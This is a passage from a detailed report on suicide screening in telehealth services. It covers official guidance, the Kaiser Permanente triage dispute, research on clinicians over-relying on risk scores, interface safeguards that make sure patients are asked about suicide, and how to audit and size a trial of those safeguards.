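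A 5% reduction would mean 95 recorded attempts instead of the 100 the department would have expected. That is a modest but worthwhile benefit for people at very high risk. However, the result comes from a comparison of groups rather than a randomised trial, so the adjustment may have missed some differences between them. It also reflects the whole programme, and a model without the safety plans and extra contact might have no effect.

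The REACH VET threshold suits intensive outreach but would be far too high for deciding which patients to ask about suicide. In the study by Simon and colleagues, even a cutoff that flagged ten times the share of patients missed most suicide attempts.

This combined policy requires the most work, since staff must screen everyone and also respond to the model's scores. It may also draw attention away from patients with low scores, especially if busy clinicians rush the questions because a score is low. None of these studies compared the three policies. For a mental health service, though, the combined policy uses the model where it has shown some value and doesn't rely on a low score to rule anyone out. A clinic that can't yet screen everyone could start with targeted screening, as long as its staff keep asking the questions they already ask.

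### What official bodies recommend

The USPSTF recommends screening all adults for depression. It neither recommends nor opposes screening for suicide risk, because it found insufficient evidence to weigh the benefits against the harms. It calls this an "I statement" and advises clinicians to use their own judgment.

Secondary sources sometimes misreport this. The headline of Patient Care's *USPSTF*, a news article for primary care doctors, tells them to screen adults for suicide risk. The article then reports inconclusive evidence about suicide screening for older adults, but the panel reached that conclusion for adults of all ages. A vendor or manager could make the opposite mistake and cite the I statement as advice not to ask about suicide.

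The statement also applies only to adults aged 19 or over who have no diagnosed mental disorder and no recognisable signs of depression or suicide risk, a narrower group than many summaries imply. A person who books a telehealth appointment for low mood usually doesn't fit that description. The statement therefore doesn't justify skipping suicide screening in a mental health service, though it is a fair reason for a general practice to hesitate before screening everyone.

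The Joint Commission, a private US body that accredits healthcare organisations, takes a firmer position. Its *National Patient Safety Goals Effective January 2025 for the Telehealth Program* (2024) require accredited organisations to use a validated tool to screen "all individuals served" aged 12 and over for suicidal ideation. If a patient screens positive, staff must assess them, including by asking directly about suicidal thoughts, plans, intent and behaviour. Organisations must also monitor whether their screening policies work and act to improve compliance. The Joint Commission's *2026 Telehealth National Patient Safety Goals* (2026) keep the goal of reducing suicide risk under the same number, NPSG.15.01.01.

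An accredited telehealth service therefore can't use a low score to excuse a patient from screening. The rule doesn't mention automated scores, but a model that calculates a probability from records probably can't count as the screening tool, because the patient doesn't answer any questions. The Joint Commission lists the PHQ-9 as an example of a validated tool, so a service can comply by having every patient answer question 9 on a form, but probably not by using the PHQ-8 alone. The telehealth wording doesn't specify how often to repeat the screening, so one questionnaire at intake could satisfy the rule and still miss suicidal thoughts that develop later.

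Hospitals have a narrower duty. OR Manager reports that National Performance Goal 8 replaced the older suicide goal for hospitals on 1 January 2026, while behavioural health organisations remained under the older one. According to the Joint Commission's *Reducing the Risk for Suicide*, the new goal requires hospitals to screen all patients whose main reason for treatment is a behavioural health condition. A hospital could comply without screening a patient who came in with a broken wrist. A telehealth manager who copies a hospital's policy could easily leave out patients whom the telehealth rule covers.

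English guidance mainly addresses how staff use risk categories. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for the NHS, published its current self-harm guideline in 2022. It tells staff not to use risk assessment tools and scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who should receive treatment. It also advises against sorting people into low, medium and high risk for these purposes. In its 2025 guidance, *Staying safe from suicide*, NHS England likewise asks mental health staff to move away from risk prediction and to work with each patient to understand and manage their safety.

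Neither position is a reason to stop asking about suicide. NICE wants staff to assess the needs of everyone who has self-harmed, which they can't do well without talking about it. Its guideline doesn't directly cover a depression score for a general telehealth population, but using such a score to decide who gets a conversation would be much like what NICE warns against.

### Whether emergency departments should have to use a model

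Participants in the 2026 US competition for psychiatry residents debated whether accrediting bodies should require emergency departments to use AI to sort patients by suicide risk. Psychiatric Times published both sides in an article by some of the participants and a judge.

Supporters of a requirement argue that clinicians predict suicide attempts poorly, and they cite the Mass General Brigham comparison, Vanderbilt's combined scores and REACH VET. They say a national requirement would push hospitals to replace outdated record systems. They also argue that developers can audit and correct a biased model more easily than a biased clinician. Their example is a commercial algorithm that underestimated the needs of people who used less care because it used healthcare costs to estimate illness. It performed much better after recalibration with direct measures of health.

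Opponents reply that the research isn't good enough to justify a mandate. A 2025 review examined 23 earlier reviews of AI models for suicide prediction and rated only 4% of them highly rigorous. Opponents add that because suicide attempts are rare, even an accurate model's flags would mostly be false alarms. A false alarm in an emergency department may do considerable harm because it could contribute to an involuntary hold. They want randomised trials in emergency departments to show fewer attempts or deaths before any accreditor requires the technology. They also point out that REACH VET worked with outpatients who received structured follow-up, which a crowded emergency department may not be able to provide.

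They also raise automation bias. Their most relevant example is a 2025 study of mental health decisions in primary care, in which physicians changed their treatment recommendations to match the AI in nearly two-thirds of the cases where it disagreed with their first judgment. Some of those changes were inappropriate. The study is closer to depression care than the pathology and mammography experiments, but it examined treatment recommendations and doesn't show whether the physicians asked patients fewer questions.

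The opponents' claim that AI hallucinates up to 94% of the time is much weaker. Hallucination is a fault of systems that generate text, while the risk models in this debate calculate a probability from recorded data. The data may be wrong, as opponents also argue, but that is a different problem.

The supporters' best evidence is for using a model alongside direct questions about suicide. At both Mass General Brigham and Vanderbilt, the best results depended on staff having asked patients those questions. An accreditor could use these results to argue for universal screening with added follow-up, but not for letting a model decide which patients are asked, because neither hospital tested that.

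### The Kaiser Permanente dispute in Northern California

A service also has to decide who asks the questions. Kaiser Permanente, a large US insurer and healthcare provider, has been in contract talks for more than a year with the National Union of Healthcare Workers (NUHW), which represents about 2,400 of its mental health staff in Northern California. The union says Kaiser replaced licensed clinicians at the first point of contact with scripted telephone operators and online questionnaires. Kaiser says its AI doesn't replace human assessment or make care decisions. Both sides are trying to win a negotiation, so their statements may be slanted.

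Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a licensed clinical social worker and a member of the union's bargaining committee, worked in triage until May 2025. She told NPR's *AI in the mental health care workforce is met with fear, pushback* that a licensed clinician used to screen each patient for 10 to 15 minutes. Now, she said, unlicensed operators do the screening from a script, or the patient completes a Kaiser e-visit. Her colleague Harimandir Khalsa said the triage team at Walnut Creek had shrunk from nine people to three. Romeo (2026) reports in *Mental Health Workers Say Algorithmic Triage Is Hurting Patients* that up to a third of the almost two dozen triage calls Khalsa takes each day are with patients who have struggled to get appropriate care.

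NUHW called a one-day strike on 18 March 2026 over the changes to triage. It said most patients now answer yes-or-no prompts, and telephone operators and AI decide the next step. The union also wants Kaiser to accept wording from its 2025 Southern California contract, which says new technology is meant to assist therapists, not replace them.

In July the union complained to California's Department of Managed Health Care about the e-visit. CalMatters' *Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients* (2026) explains that patients who think they may have anxiety or depression answer multiple-choice questions. According to the complaint, the tool then immediately recommends care, such as virtual therapy, a health education class or a self-care app. Union members say they have seen no evidence that a licensed clinician reviews the answers first. In CBS News' *Kaiser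 mental health workers bring contract fight over AI*, Marcucci-Morris said that a treatment plan appears in less than two seconds.

In a message to staff before the strike, Kaiser Permanente (2026) said it was "categorically untrue" that it intends to replace clinicians with AI. It said it had increased the number of its licensed mental health clinicians in Northern California by 25% over five years and had never laid any off there. This is stronger evidence against the claim about layoffs than against the claim about triage, because a company can hire more therapists while moving them out of triage.

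Kaiser also defends the e-visit as a faster, optional way into care. It told CBS News that therapists and union representatives had helped develop the tool, and that every screen shows a phone number for reaching a live person. According to KQED's *‘Unacceptable’: San Francisco Officials Question Kaiser’s Approach to AI in Mental Health*, Kaiser says it trains clerical staff to pass emergencies to clinicians. Speed matters to Kaiser, which agreed in 2023 to pay a $50 million fine after state regulators found serious delays in its mental health care.

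Kaiser acknowledges that patients can enter mental health care through the e-visit and that clerical staff make appointments. Its clinicians use AI tools to transcribe sessions, which the union also objects to, but transcription is separate from triage. Kaiser told NPR in spring 2026 that it was evaluating AI tools from Limbic, a British company, to help patients access care, but wasn't using them yet.

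The claim that AI decides which care patients receive is still unproven. Kaiser says the e-visit doesn't use AI to diagnose patients, make clinical decisions or determine medical necessity, but it gave CalMatters no details of the technology. The complaint calls the tool "a digital, automated algorithm", which could mean a fixed set of rules, such as offering a class to anyone who scores below a certain total. In an earlier blog post, Kaiser said that a health professional reviews e-visit answers and that patients receive a response within four hours. Both accounts could be true if the tool makes an instant recommendation and somebody reviews it later. The state regulator is investigating and hasn't published findings.

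The effect on patients is also unproven. Marcucci-Morris says the patients who reach her now have much more severe symptoms because the new system wrongly judged that they could wait. Clinicians who see patients after triage are well placed to notice such errors, but growing demand could also bring in sicker patients. The union's public statements don't include a count of misdirected patients before and after the change. KALW's *SF Supervisors push back on Kaiser’s use of AI in mental health care* (2026) reported that the two sides still had no agreement as of early September.

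For suicide screening, whether the e-visit asks every patient about suicide matters more than whether it counts as AI. The therapists told San Francisco officials that the old triage teams had screened callers for self-harm, but neither side has said publicly whether the new script and questionnaire do. A scripted operator could ask more consistently than a rushed clinician, and SAMHSA says people without formal mental health training can use the C-SSRS. But the operator might miss hesitation in a caller's voice, and the e-visit can't detect it. If the questionnaire shows a suicide question only to patients whose earlier answers suggest severe depression, Kaiser is using targeted screening, whether or not it uses AI to do so.

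## Arranging the session so that the question is asked

Even if a service decides that every patient should be asked about suicide, some sessions may still go like the invented one, in which nobody asks. To prevent that, the service can change what the software shows, when it shows it and what the clinician has to record.

| Point in the session | Safeguard | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
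| Intake form | Suicide questions that no score can switch off | Remote services already ask this way | Staff must respond to worrying answers between sessions |
| Start of the call | Confirm location, privacy and a contact, and plan for a dropped call | Professional advice and service protocols | A minute or two |
| During the call | Hide the score until the clinician has asked and recorded a judgement | Experiments outside suicide care, with mixed results | Longer sessions, and good advice arrives later |
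| While the score is hidden | Interruptive alert for a high score | A randomised trial in suicide screening | Alert fatigue, and silence may seem reassuring |
| After the patient answers | Required field for the answer | Proposed, with indirect support | More typing, and some false entries |
| When the score appears | Wording that states what the score did not assess | Proposed, and related experiments are discouraging | Very little, but services may expect too much of it |
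| Choosing the next step | The most worrying of score, questionnaire and interview decides | Proposed, though some services follow part of it | More assessments |

### Suicide questions that no score can switch off

The first safeguard is to set the intake software to show every patient the suicide questions, regardless of their earlier answers or a model's risk score. Staff can test this by completing the form as a patient with no symptoms and checking that the questions still appear. A form that relies on the PHQ-2 or the PHQ-8 alone will fail this test because neither questionnaire asks about suicide.

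MindSpot, an Australian clinic that treats anxiety and depression remotely, works in roughly this way. According to *Procedures for risk management and a review of crisis referrals*, its online assessment ends with questions about whether patients think life is not worth living and whether they plan or intend to end their lives. Patients who answer "yes" to either immediately see contact details for crisis services, and a therapist phones them as soon as practicable. This example shows that a remote service can run such a system, but it doesn't show how many more patients the system finds than a form that lets some people skip the questions.

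Worrying answers to question 9 can arrive at any hour, which is why some services dropped it. *Mind-Body Treatment for International English-Speaking Adults With Neurofibromatosis via Live Videoconferencing*, a trial protocol for people with a genetic condition, describes a full response. Any answer above "not at all" on the suicide item triggers an automatic email to three members of the research team. The lead investigator, a clinical psychologist, then phones the participant to assess the risk. A service that can't respond at any hour could ask patients to answer the suicide questions just before the call, when a clinician is about to see them.

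The clinician still asks in the session, whatever the patient answered on the form.

### Location, privacy, a contact and a dropped call

A clinician who doesn't know how she would get help to a patient has a reason to avoid asking about suicide. She can remove that reason in the first minute or two of the call.

The clinician starts by asking where the patient is, because the address in the record is no help if the patient is calling from a hotel. Deconstructing Stigma's *Mitigating Liability for Clinicians Working in All Settings, Including Telepsych and EMR* summarises advice from Donna Vanderpool, a risk manager at a company that insures psychiatrists, to ask for the patient's physical address at the start of every telehealth session.

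Next, the clinician checks whether anyone can overhear. *The transition to Teletherapy* mentions headphones as an aid to privacy, especially if the therapist suspects violence between partners. With headphones on, the patient can answer yes-or-no questions, such as those in the C-SSRS screener, without revealing what was asked. If he still can't speak freely, she can arrange another time that day.

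The patient also names somebody the service may call in an emergency. In the neurofibromatosis trial, participants give two contacts at enrolment, who are called if the psychologist can't reach the participant within 24 hours of a worrying answer. That would be far too long to wait if a patient had just said he intends to attempt suicide and then disappeared from the video call. The patient should choose the contact, since he may fear the person he lives with. For children and adolescents, one institution's protocol in *From Pandemic to Progression* requires a responsible adult to be reachable throughout the appointment and, if necessary, to help take the patient to hospital.

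Finally, the clinician and patient agree on what to do if the call drops. *School-Based Suicide Risk Assessment Using eHealth for Youth* recommends going over a backup plan at the start of the session. The hazards of remote care listed in *Synthesis of the Evidence on What Works for Whom in Telemental Health* include a connection failing during a risk assessment and a patient suddenly leaving for no clear reason. The clinician can't always tell which has happened, so the plan needs to cover both. For example, she might phone the patient at once, then his contact, and then send emergency services to the address he gave if she has reason to fear for his safety.

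These steps come from professional advice and working protocols, so it's hard to say how much each one helps. *Assessment of suicidal ideation via telemedicine* (Accorsi, Lima and colleagues, 2023) notes that there is no consensus on how to respond when a remote patient asks for immediate help. Some nursing staff interviewed for *Creating a Safety Net* were unsure of a patient's condition when they couldn't see him, and one doubted that anyone could do a proper structured assessment by phone. A worrying answer on a voice call may therefore need a follow-up by video or in person.

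### Hiding the score until the clinician has asked

Under this safeguard, the clinician talks to the patient, asks about suicide, and records his answer and her own brief judgement before the software shows the score. She then has her own estimate to compare with the score, which should weaken the anchoring that Rosbach and colleagues found in pathology experts.

The most direct support comes from a teacher-training study, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026). Yan recruited 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university, who read short classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group chose before seeing an AI recommendation and could then change their answers, another saw the recommendation first, and a third had no AI. Six of the 12 recommendations were deliberately misleading.

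When the advice was misleading, trainees who had judged first gave the right plan and reason in 53.5% of cases, compared with 37.3% for those who had seen the advice first. They were also much less likely to copy the misleading answer in full (25.8% versus 46.8%). When the advice was sound, the two groups did about equally well (65.2% and 66.2%), but Yan cautions that the trial wasn't designed to prove them equal. The confidence interval doesn't rule out a real loss among those who judged first, which could happen if people hold on to an answer once they've committed to it.

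The study differed considerably from a telehealth session. The participants were students, half the advice was wrong, and each scenario contained all the evidence they needed, whereas a clinician has to get the evidence by asking the patient. If the software only requires the clinician to enter a judgement before it shows the score, she can type "mild low mood, no concerns" without having asked about suicide. The software should therefore also require her to enter the patient's answer to a question about suicide.

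In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) tested a looser version of the idea and found that it did not protect people from the AI's errors. In their third experiment, 197 people recruited online looked at images of coloured cells and decided whether each sample showed an invented disease. Half of them classified 40 images alone and then 40 with an AI system's suggestions, which were always wrong for one type of image. This group misclassified 7% of those images when working alone and 37% with the suggestions.

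This is consistent with Yan's result, because participants in the second phase had practised without AI but saw each suggestion together with the image, before they had judged the case themselves. Years of experience without a score may therefore not protect a clinician once she has one on her screen. The other half of the participants used the AI first, and their error rate fell only from 37% to 33% when it was switched off. If the same happens in clinics, a service that removes a misleading score can't assume that its clinicians will immediately return to their old habits. The task was artificial, though, and the participants weren't clinicians.

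*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes a simulated legal task in which people who judged a case before receiving incorrect AI support made judgments closer to the evidence in the testimonies than people who received the support first.

The best evidence on the other side is *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a study that gave 70 US physicians up to six written diagnostic cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss them. Physicians who consulted the AI from the start averaged 85%, and those who answered alone before consulting it averaged 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the test closest to practice, the physicians who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9% better, a statistically significant difference. The AI was a strong diagnostician and nobody had planted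 errors in its advice, so seeing its opinion early was more likely to help than to mislead.

Judging first therefore seems to help when advice is bad and may hurt when it is good. For suicide screening, the trade-off is probably worthwhile. A clinician can infer little about suicide risk from a low depression score, even a correct one, so she loses little by seeing it fifteen minutes later. The extra time also looks manageable. In Everett and colleagues' study, physicians took about a minute longer per case when they answered alone first, or about a minute and a half when the analysis excludes those who did not follow the instructions.

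Hiding the score won't keep a clinician's judgement independent if something else on the screen, such as a colour-coded appointment list, reveals it. A colleague's note that reads "low risk" could influence her even more. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the odds that a second radiologist overturned a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when that opinion came from AI as when it came from a human. A service that hides its score may therefore want to hide earlier summary ratings too, while keeping the patient's own past answers and any history of suicide attempts visible.

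The AI's score also has to be independent of the clinician's judgment. Everett and colleagues saw signs that the physician's answers influenced an AI analysis that was meant to be separate. If a telehealth service calculates its score from the clinician's draft note, a low score may only reflect her first impression, and she could mistake it for confirmation.

### High scores that can't wait

Hiding the score could delay help for a patient it rates as high risk. If he mentions only poor sleep, the clinician may not ask about suicide until the last five minutes, whereas she would have started with that question if she had seen the score. If he misses the appointment, she may never reach the step that reveals the score.

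Delaying the score does little harm if the patient attends and is asked the question anyway, because a model that estimates the risk of an attempt over 90 days can't predict much about the next fifteen minutes. But if a patient has written on the form that he intends to end his life, the software should show that answer to someone at once, even if it holds back the score. If a patient with a high score misses the appointment, someone should also respond immediately, because there is no session to wait for. Hospital staff in Bentley and colleagues' focus groups raised this problem when discussing whether alerts should arrive before, at the start of or during a visit.

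A service can meet the objection by showing warnings immediately and withholding reassuring results until the clinician has asked about suicide. The warning should be an interruptive alert, which in the Vanderbilt trial led clinicians to screen far more often than a passive display did. Staff in seven of Bentley and colleagues' ten focus groups said that the system should show them such information automatically, while staff in two preferred to look it up. Half the groups also wanted the tool to prompt further assessment with specific questions or a standard scale. An alert that displays the first C-SSRS question would give the clinician wording to use.

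The service also needs to limit alerts. Of the 40 staff in the focus groups, 21 said they already received too many automated alerts from the electronic record, and 14 received more than 20 a week. A telehealth service could reserve interruptions for high scores and worrying answers, and put routine matters such as overdue questionnaires on a passive list.

### When silence becomes the reassurance

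Showing only warnings creates a new problem, because clinicians soon learn what it means when no warning appears. Suppose the software interrupts for the top 5% of scores. In the worked example, a clinician who sees no alert can infer that the risk is 0.59% instead of 1%, exactly what she would have inferred from a green label. About 19 sessions in 20 will pass without an alert, so she will have many chances to learn this.

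*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that withholding a prediction can mislead clinicians. In selective prediction, a system shows some predictions and withholds those that seem likely to do harm, usually because they are uncertain. Designers have often assumed that when a prediction is withheld, clinicians decide as they would have without any AI.

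The researchers tested that assumption with 259 hospital clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician read nine real cases of patients with severe breathing problems and decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. A patient could have more than one of these. The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw all of the AI's predictions, and 134 saw only some of them, with the rest replaced by a message that the model "defers to you". The researchers knew the correct diagnoses, so they could withhold every wrong prediction, and they also withheld a few correct ones to make the system less perfect.

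These are the results for the conditions on which the AI's predictions were mostly wrong:

| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Patients who needed treatment but didn't get it | Patients treated unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's predictions | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the bad predictions reduced the overall harm from automation bias. Clinicians recovered some of the lost accuracy, and unnecessary treatment returned to about its original level. But they failed to treat just as many patients who needed treatment as when they saw the wrong predictions, and significantly more than when they worked alone. The improvement would therefore be less useful to a service that wants to avoid missing suicidal patients.

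Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took "defers to you" to mean that the condition was absent. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn attention away from the conditions without one. The clinicians had been warned, and had to tick a box before continuing to confirm that the AI might or might not have classified the patient as having the condition and that they should make their own assessment.

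Clinicians who had used decision support before seemed to do better with AI. Their false negative rate was 2 percentage points higher with AI than without it, compared with 13 points higher among clinicians new to such tools. Training might therefore help, but the experienced group also had more physicians and older clinicians, and the comparison was exploratory.

The study used written hospital cases, and its clinicians had the test results in front of them. The problem could be worse in a telehealth service that shows only warnings. The message in the study was not meant to convey information about the patient, whereas the absence of a suicide alert does mean that the score was below the threshold, and the clinician sees no explanation of what that leaves out.

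The simplest remedy is to show the same prompt to ask about suicide in every session, whether or not there is an alert. An alert then adds a further step, such as a second conversation after a "no" or a longer assessment.

A service could also send high scores to a colleague outside the session, such as a duty clinician or a case manager who phones the patient beforehand. The session clinician sees the same screen for every patient, so she can't infer the patient's risk from it. This arrangement needs more staff, and it fails if the colleague is off sick and nobody notices. The session clinician also loses a warning that might have led her to ask more carefully, at least until she records her judgement and the software shows her the score.

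### A required field for the patient's answer

The software can withhold the score until the clinician has recorded the patient's answer about suicide. A button marked "screened" is the weakest way to do this, because a clinician can click it without asking the question. At Vanderbilt, clinicians clicked to say they would screen, but in almost half of those encounters the notes contained no assessment. It is better to have the clinician enter the patient's reply: no suicidal thoughts, a wish to be dead, thoughts of suicide, or a refusal to answer.

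The suicide-screening field also needs a "not asked" option, with a short reason. Without one, a clinician who has run out of time has to invent an answer, and a false "no" is worse than a gap because the next clinician may rely on it. For the same reason, no answer should be selected in advance.

Many record systems check required fields when the clinician closes the note, and by then the patient may have hung up. If the clinician must instead complete the suicide-screening field to see the score, she has a reason to do it during the call. A clinician who doesn't care about the score could still ignore the field, so the software might also remind her ten minutes before the session is due to end.

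An AI tool that transcribes the session may offer to complete the field from the transcript. This would save typing, but a transcript can turn "not really" into "no". *Artificial intelligence in the psychologist's toolkit* recommends that software present its output as a draft and require clinicians to confirm or edit anything with clinical consequences. That recommendation is based on a description of a commercial product and the risks of such tools, not on a trial. The wider case for a required field is also mostly inferred from how clinicians have used and avoided existing prompts.

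### What the label should say

Once the score appears, a clinician can still misread "low risk" as meaning a low risk of suicide. A safer label for the man in the invented session would read: "Mild depressive symptoms, from a form completed on Friday. This score does not assess suicidal thoughts." His answer to question 9, or the words "not asked", would appear beside it.

This takes almost no effort, and a service should do it if only because the label would be true. But experiments on other tasks suggest that extra information doesn't reliably stop people from following bad advice. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, asked people to decide whether two photographs showed the same face, with an AI system's answer on the screen. They told participants that the system was 95% accurate, 70% accurate, or of unknown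 accuracy. When the system was wrong, the stated accuracy made no clear difference to how well people did. In another of their experiments, a similarity rating helped slightly when the AI was right and not at all when it was wrong.

Kokje and colleagues also describe earlier research in which participants did better when the AI's verdict was correct, apparently because they used it despite instructions to ignore it. All of these participants were members of the public, and few of the face pairs came with a wrong verdict, so the experiments could have missed a modest benefit. The experiments also tested statements about accuracy, whereas a label that names an unasked question gives the clinician something specific to do, which may work better. But Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians undertreated patients even after confirming that they understood the system's silence, so a service would be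 unwise to rely on wording alone.

### When the score, the form and the patient disagree

By now the clinician may have three signals that don't match. Under the rule proposed here, the most worrying one determines the next step, however reassuring the others are. When a patient has just said that he thinks about suicide, averaging the signals or going with the majority would let a low depression score and an old form outweigh his statement.

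The next step should depend on which signal is the worrying one, because they differ in urgency and meaning.

| Worrying signal | Reassuring signals | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The patient reports suicidal thoughts in the session | Low score, "not at all" on question 9 | Complete the C-SSRS and carry out a suicide risk assessment before the call ends |
| A positive answer to question 9 | Low score, and the patient denies suicidal thoughts in the session | Ask what he meant by his answer on the form, then complete the C-SSRS |
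| A high score from a suicide risk model | "Not at all" on question 9, and the patient denies suicidal thoughts in the session | Return to the subject in different words, complete the C-SSRS and arrange earlier follow-up |

A high depression-risk score would call for much the same response as the third row, with more attention to the depression. The rule does not require hospital admission or exclude any treatment in any of these cases. It sets only the minimum that the clinician must do, so it differs from the use of scores that NICE warns against.

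Some services already follow part of the rule. MindSpot and the neurofibromatosis trial respond to a positive answer regardless of the patient's other results. The clinic in the Washington pilot intended its flag to work the same way, although clinicians rarely acted on it.

The pilot's figures indicate how much work the rule might add. Patients answered 2 or 3 on question 9 in 462 of the clinic's 4,789 encounters. Adding the encounters that only the model flagged brings the total to 566, so the share needing a C-SSRS rises from about 10% to 12%. If any answer above 0 counts as worrying, the total is 1,300, or 27%. The questionnaire threshold therefore affects the workload far more than the model does. These counts leave out patients who would disclose suicidal thoughts only when a clinician asked.

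The rule will also produce unnecessary assessments. Bentley and colleagues argue that models may be especially accurate at the very bottom of the range, and that very low scores could help clinicians recognise patients who may not need further intervention. Using scores this way is reasonable when the form and the interview are also reassuring, for instance in deciding how soon to call again. But a clinician who follows the rule cannot use a very low score to dismiss a mildly worrying answer, even when the score is right. The loss is small because the first response to such an answer is a few more questions. It would be much larger if the rule led straight to an emergency referral.

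### The invented session with the safeguards in place

The 41-year-old man fills in the intake form on his phone on Friday evening. This time it includes question 9, and he answers "not at all". No alert appears. On Tuesday, two minutes before the call, his clinician opens the dashboard and sees his medication, his two lines about sleeping badly and his dated answer to question 9. For every patient, the dashboard now shows a notice in place of the green label, explaining that the score will appear once she has recorded the patient's answer about suicide.

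The clinician begins by asking the patient where he is. He is staying with his sister, forty miles from the address in his record, and he gives the clinician her address. He has a room to himself and his headphones on. He names his sister as his contact, and they agree that if the call drops, the clinician will phone him straight away, then his sister.

They talk about his sleep and his new manager. With twenty minutes left, she tells him she asks all her patients the next few questions. Has he wished, in the past month, that he were dead or could go to sleep and not wake up? He says yes, most nights this week. Has he had thoughts of killing himself? He takes a while to answer, then says he has, since Sunday. She asks the remaining C-SSRS questions. He has no plan and doesn't intend to act on the thoughts, and he has never made an attempt or prepared for one.

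She records his answer and her own judgement that he needs a fuller assessment today. The software then shows that his score from Friday's form is low, indicating mild depressive symptoms, and that it does not assess suicidal thoughts. His answer to question 9 is also reassuring. Both may have been accurate on Friday, but his thoughts of suicide began two days later. Under the rule, she bases the next step on what he has just told her.

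She spends the rest of the call on the assessment. Together they write a safety plan, which briefly lists his warning signs, things that help and people he can call. He agrees that she can speak to his sister. She books their next call for Thursday instead of in four weeks. The session runs ten minutes over, and her next patient has to wait.

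## Checking for missed screening and assigning responsibility

The clinician in the redesigned session asked about suicide, but the service can't tell from one session whether her colleagues do. When the score displaces the question, patients rarely complain, because they seldom know that someone should have asked. To detect displacement, the service has to compare how often clinicians ask about suicide when they can see the score with how often they ask when they can't.

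### What to count

The main measure is the share of sessions in which a clinician asked the patient directly about suicide, calculated separately for each score band. If high scores lead clinicians to ask more often, an overall figure can partly hide a drop in questioning among patients with low scores. In this invented example, a service compares 1,000 sessions from before it displayed the score with 1,000 from afterwards.

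| Score band | Sessions in each period | Asked, score hidden | Asked, score displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 800 | 720 (90%) | 640 (80%) |
| High | 200 | 184 (92%) | 196 (98%) |
| All | 1,000 | 904 (90%) | 836 (84%) |

Clinicians asked 80 fewer patients with low scores about suicide. A manager who reviewed only the patients with high scores would miss this and conclude that screening had improved.

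The service should count suicide questions on the intake form separately from those a clinician asks. Otherwise, if every patient answers question 9 on the form, the service will report that 100% of patients were asked, even if no clinician ever raises the subject. A blank field counts as "not asked", and a refusal to answer counts as "asked".

Suicides and suicide attempts are too rare to serve as the main measure. Suppose missed screening raised the share of visits followed by an attempt within 90 days from 0.6% to 0.7%. The service would need about 101,000 visits in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, according to the sample-size formula below. It would then have to wait 90 days after the last visit to count attempts, and some would never reach its records. A year without a known death is therefore very weak evidence that clinicians are asking about suicide. The service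 should still review every death and attempt it learns about, because a single review may uncover a faulty form.

A completed field doesn't prove that the clinician asked. Many of the clicks at Vanderbilt had no assessment behind them, which suggests as much. If patients have consented to session recordings, the service can check a sample of entries against them. Suppose clinicians mark 92% of sessions as "asked", but reviewers hear the question in only 85 of 100 recordings of those sessions. Clinicians then asked in about 78% of all sessions. The service can also ask patients afterwards whether anyone raised the subject, and look for entries that clinicians made after the call ended.

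All of these checks have weaknesses. Patients forget, and clinicians who know that someone may listen to a recording probably ask more often. The service should check entries from before and after it displays the score, because clinicians who trust a low score might also become quicker to click "asked".

### Hide the score first, then randomise who sees it

Before showing clinicians the scores, the service can run the software in the background for a few months, as Vanderbilt did with VSAIL. It can then group the sessions into score bands and measure how often clinicians who haven't seen the scores ask patients in each band about suicide. Clinicians may already ask low-scoring patients less often because those patients seem well. If so, an auditor who started counting only after the launch would wrongly attribute that difference to the score.

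A comparison of the two periods can't rule out other causes, such as new staff or a busy winter. The service can deal with this by randomly choosing which clinicians see the score, while still requiring all of them to ask every patient about suicide. If clinicians who see the score ask fewer of their low-scoring patients about suicide than clinicians who don't, the display is very probably the cause.

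Randomising clinicians is better than randomising sessions, because a clinician who sees the score in half her sessions may develop habits that carry over to the other half. Switching each clinician between the two arrangements has a similar problem, since Vicente and Matute's participants kept making many of the AI's errors after the researchers took the AI away.

The service should decide in advance how large a fall in screening would make it hide the score from everyone. It should also keep tracking screening rates after the trial ends, because clinicians who know they are in a trial may be unusually careful.

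### How many sessions the trial needs

The number of sessions needed in each group depends on how large a fall the service wants to detect. The usual approximate formula is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share of patients whom clinicians ask without the score, and p₂ is the share they ask with it. The value of z₁ is 1.96 for the conventional 5% significance level (two-sided). The value of z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size if it is real. For a fall from 90% to 80%:

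n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.20) ÷ 0.10² = 7.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01 = 196

This assumes that every session is independent, but some clinicians nearly always ask and others often don't. Twenty sessions with one clinician therefore provide less information than one session with each of twenty clinicians. To correct for this, the service multiplies n by the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

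In this formula, m is the number of sessions per clinician. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the proportion of the variation in screening that comes from differences between clinicians. With 20 sessions per clinician and an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. The trial then needs about 382 sessions (196 × 1.95) and 20 clinicians per group.

| Fall in the share asked | Sessions per group if independent | Sessions per group with 20 per clinician and an ICC of 0.05 |
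|---|---|---|
| 90% to 70% | 59 | 115 |
| 90% to 80% | 196 | 382 |
| 90% to 85% | 682 | 1,330 |
| 50% to 40% | 384 | 749 |

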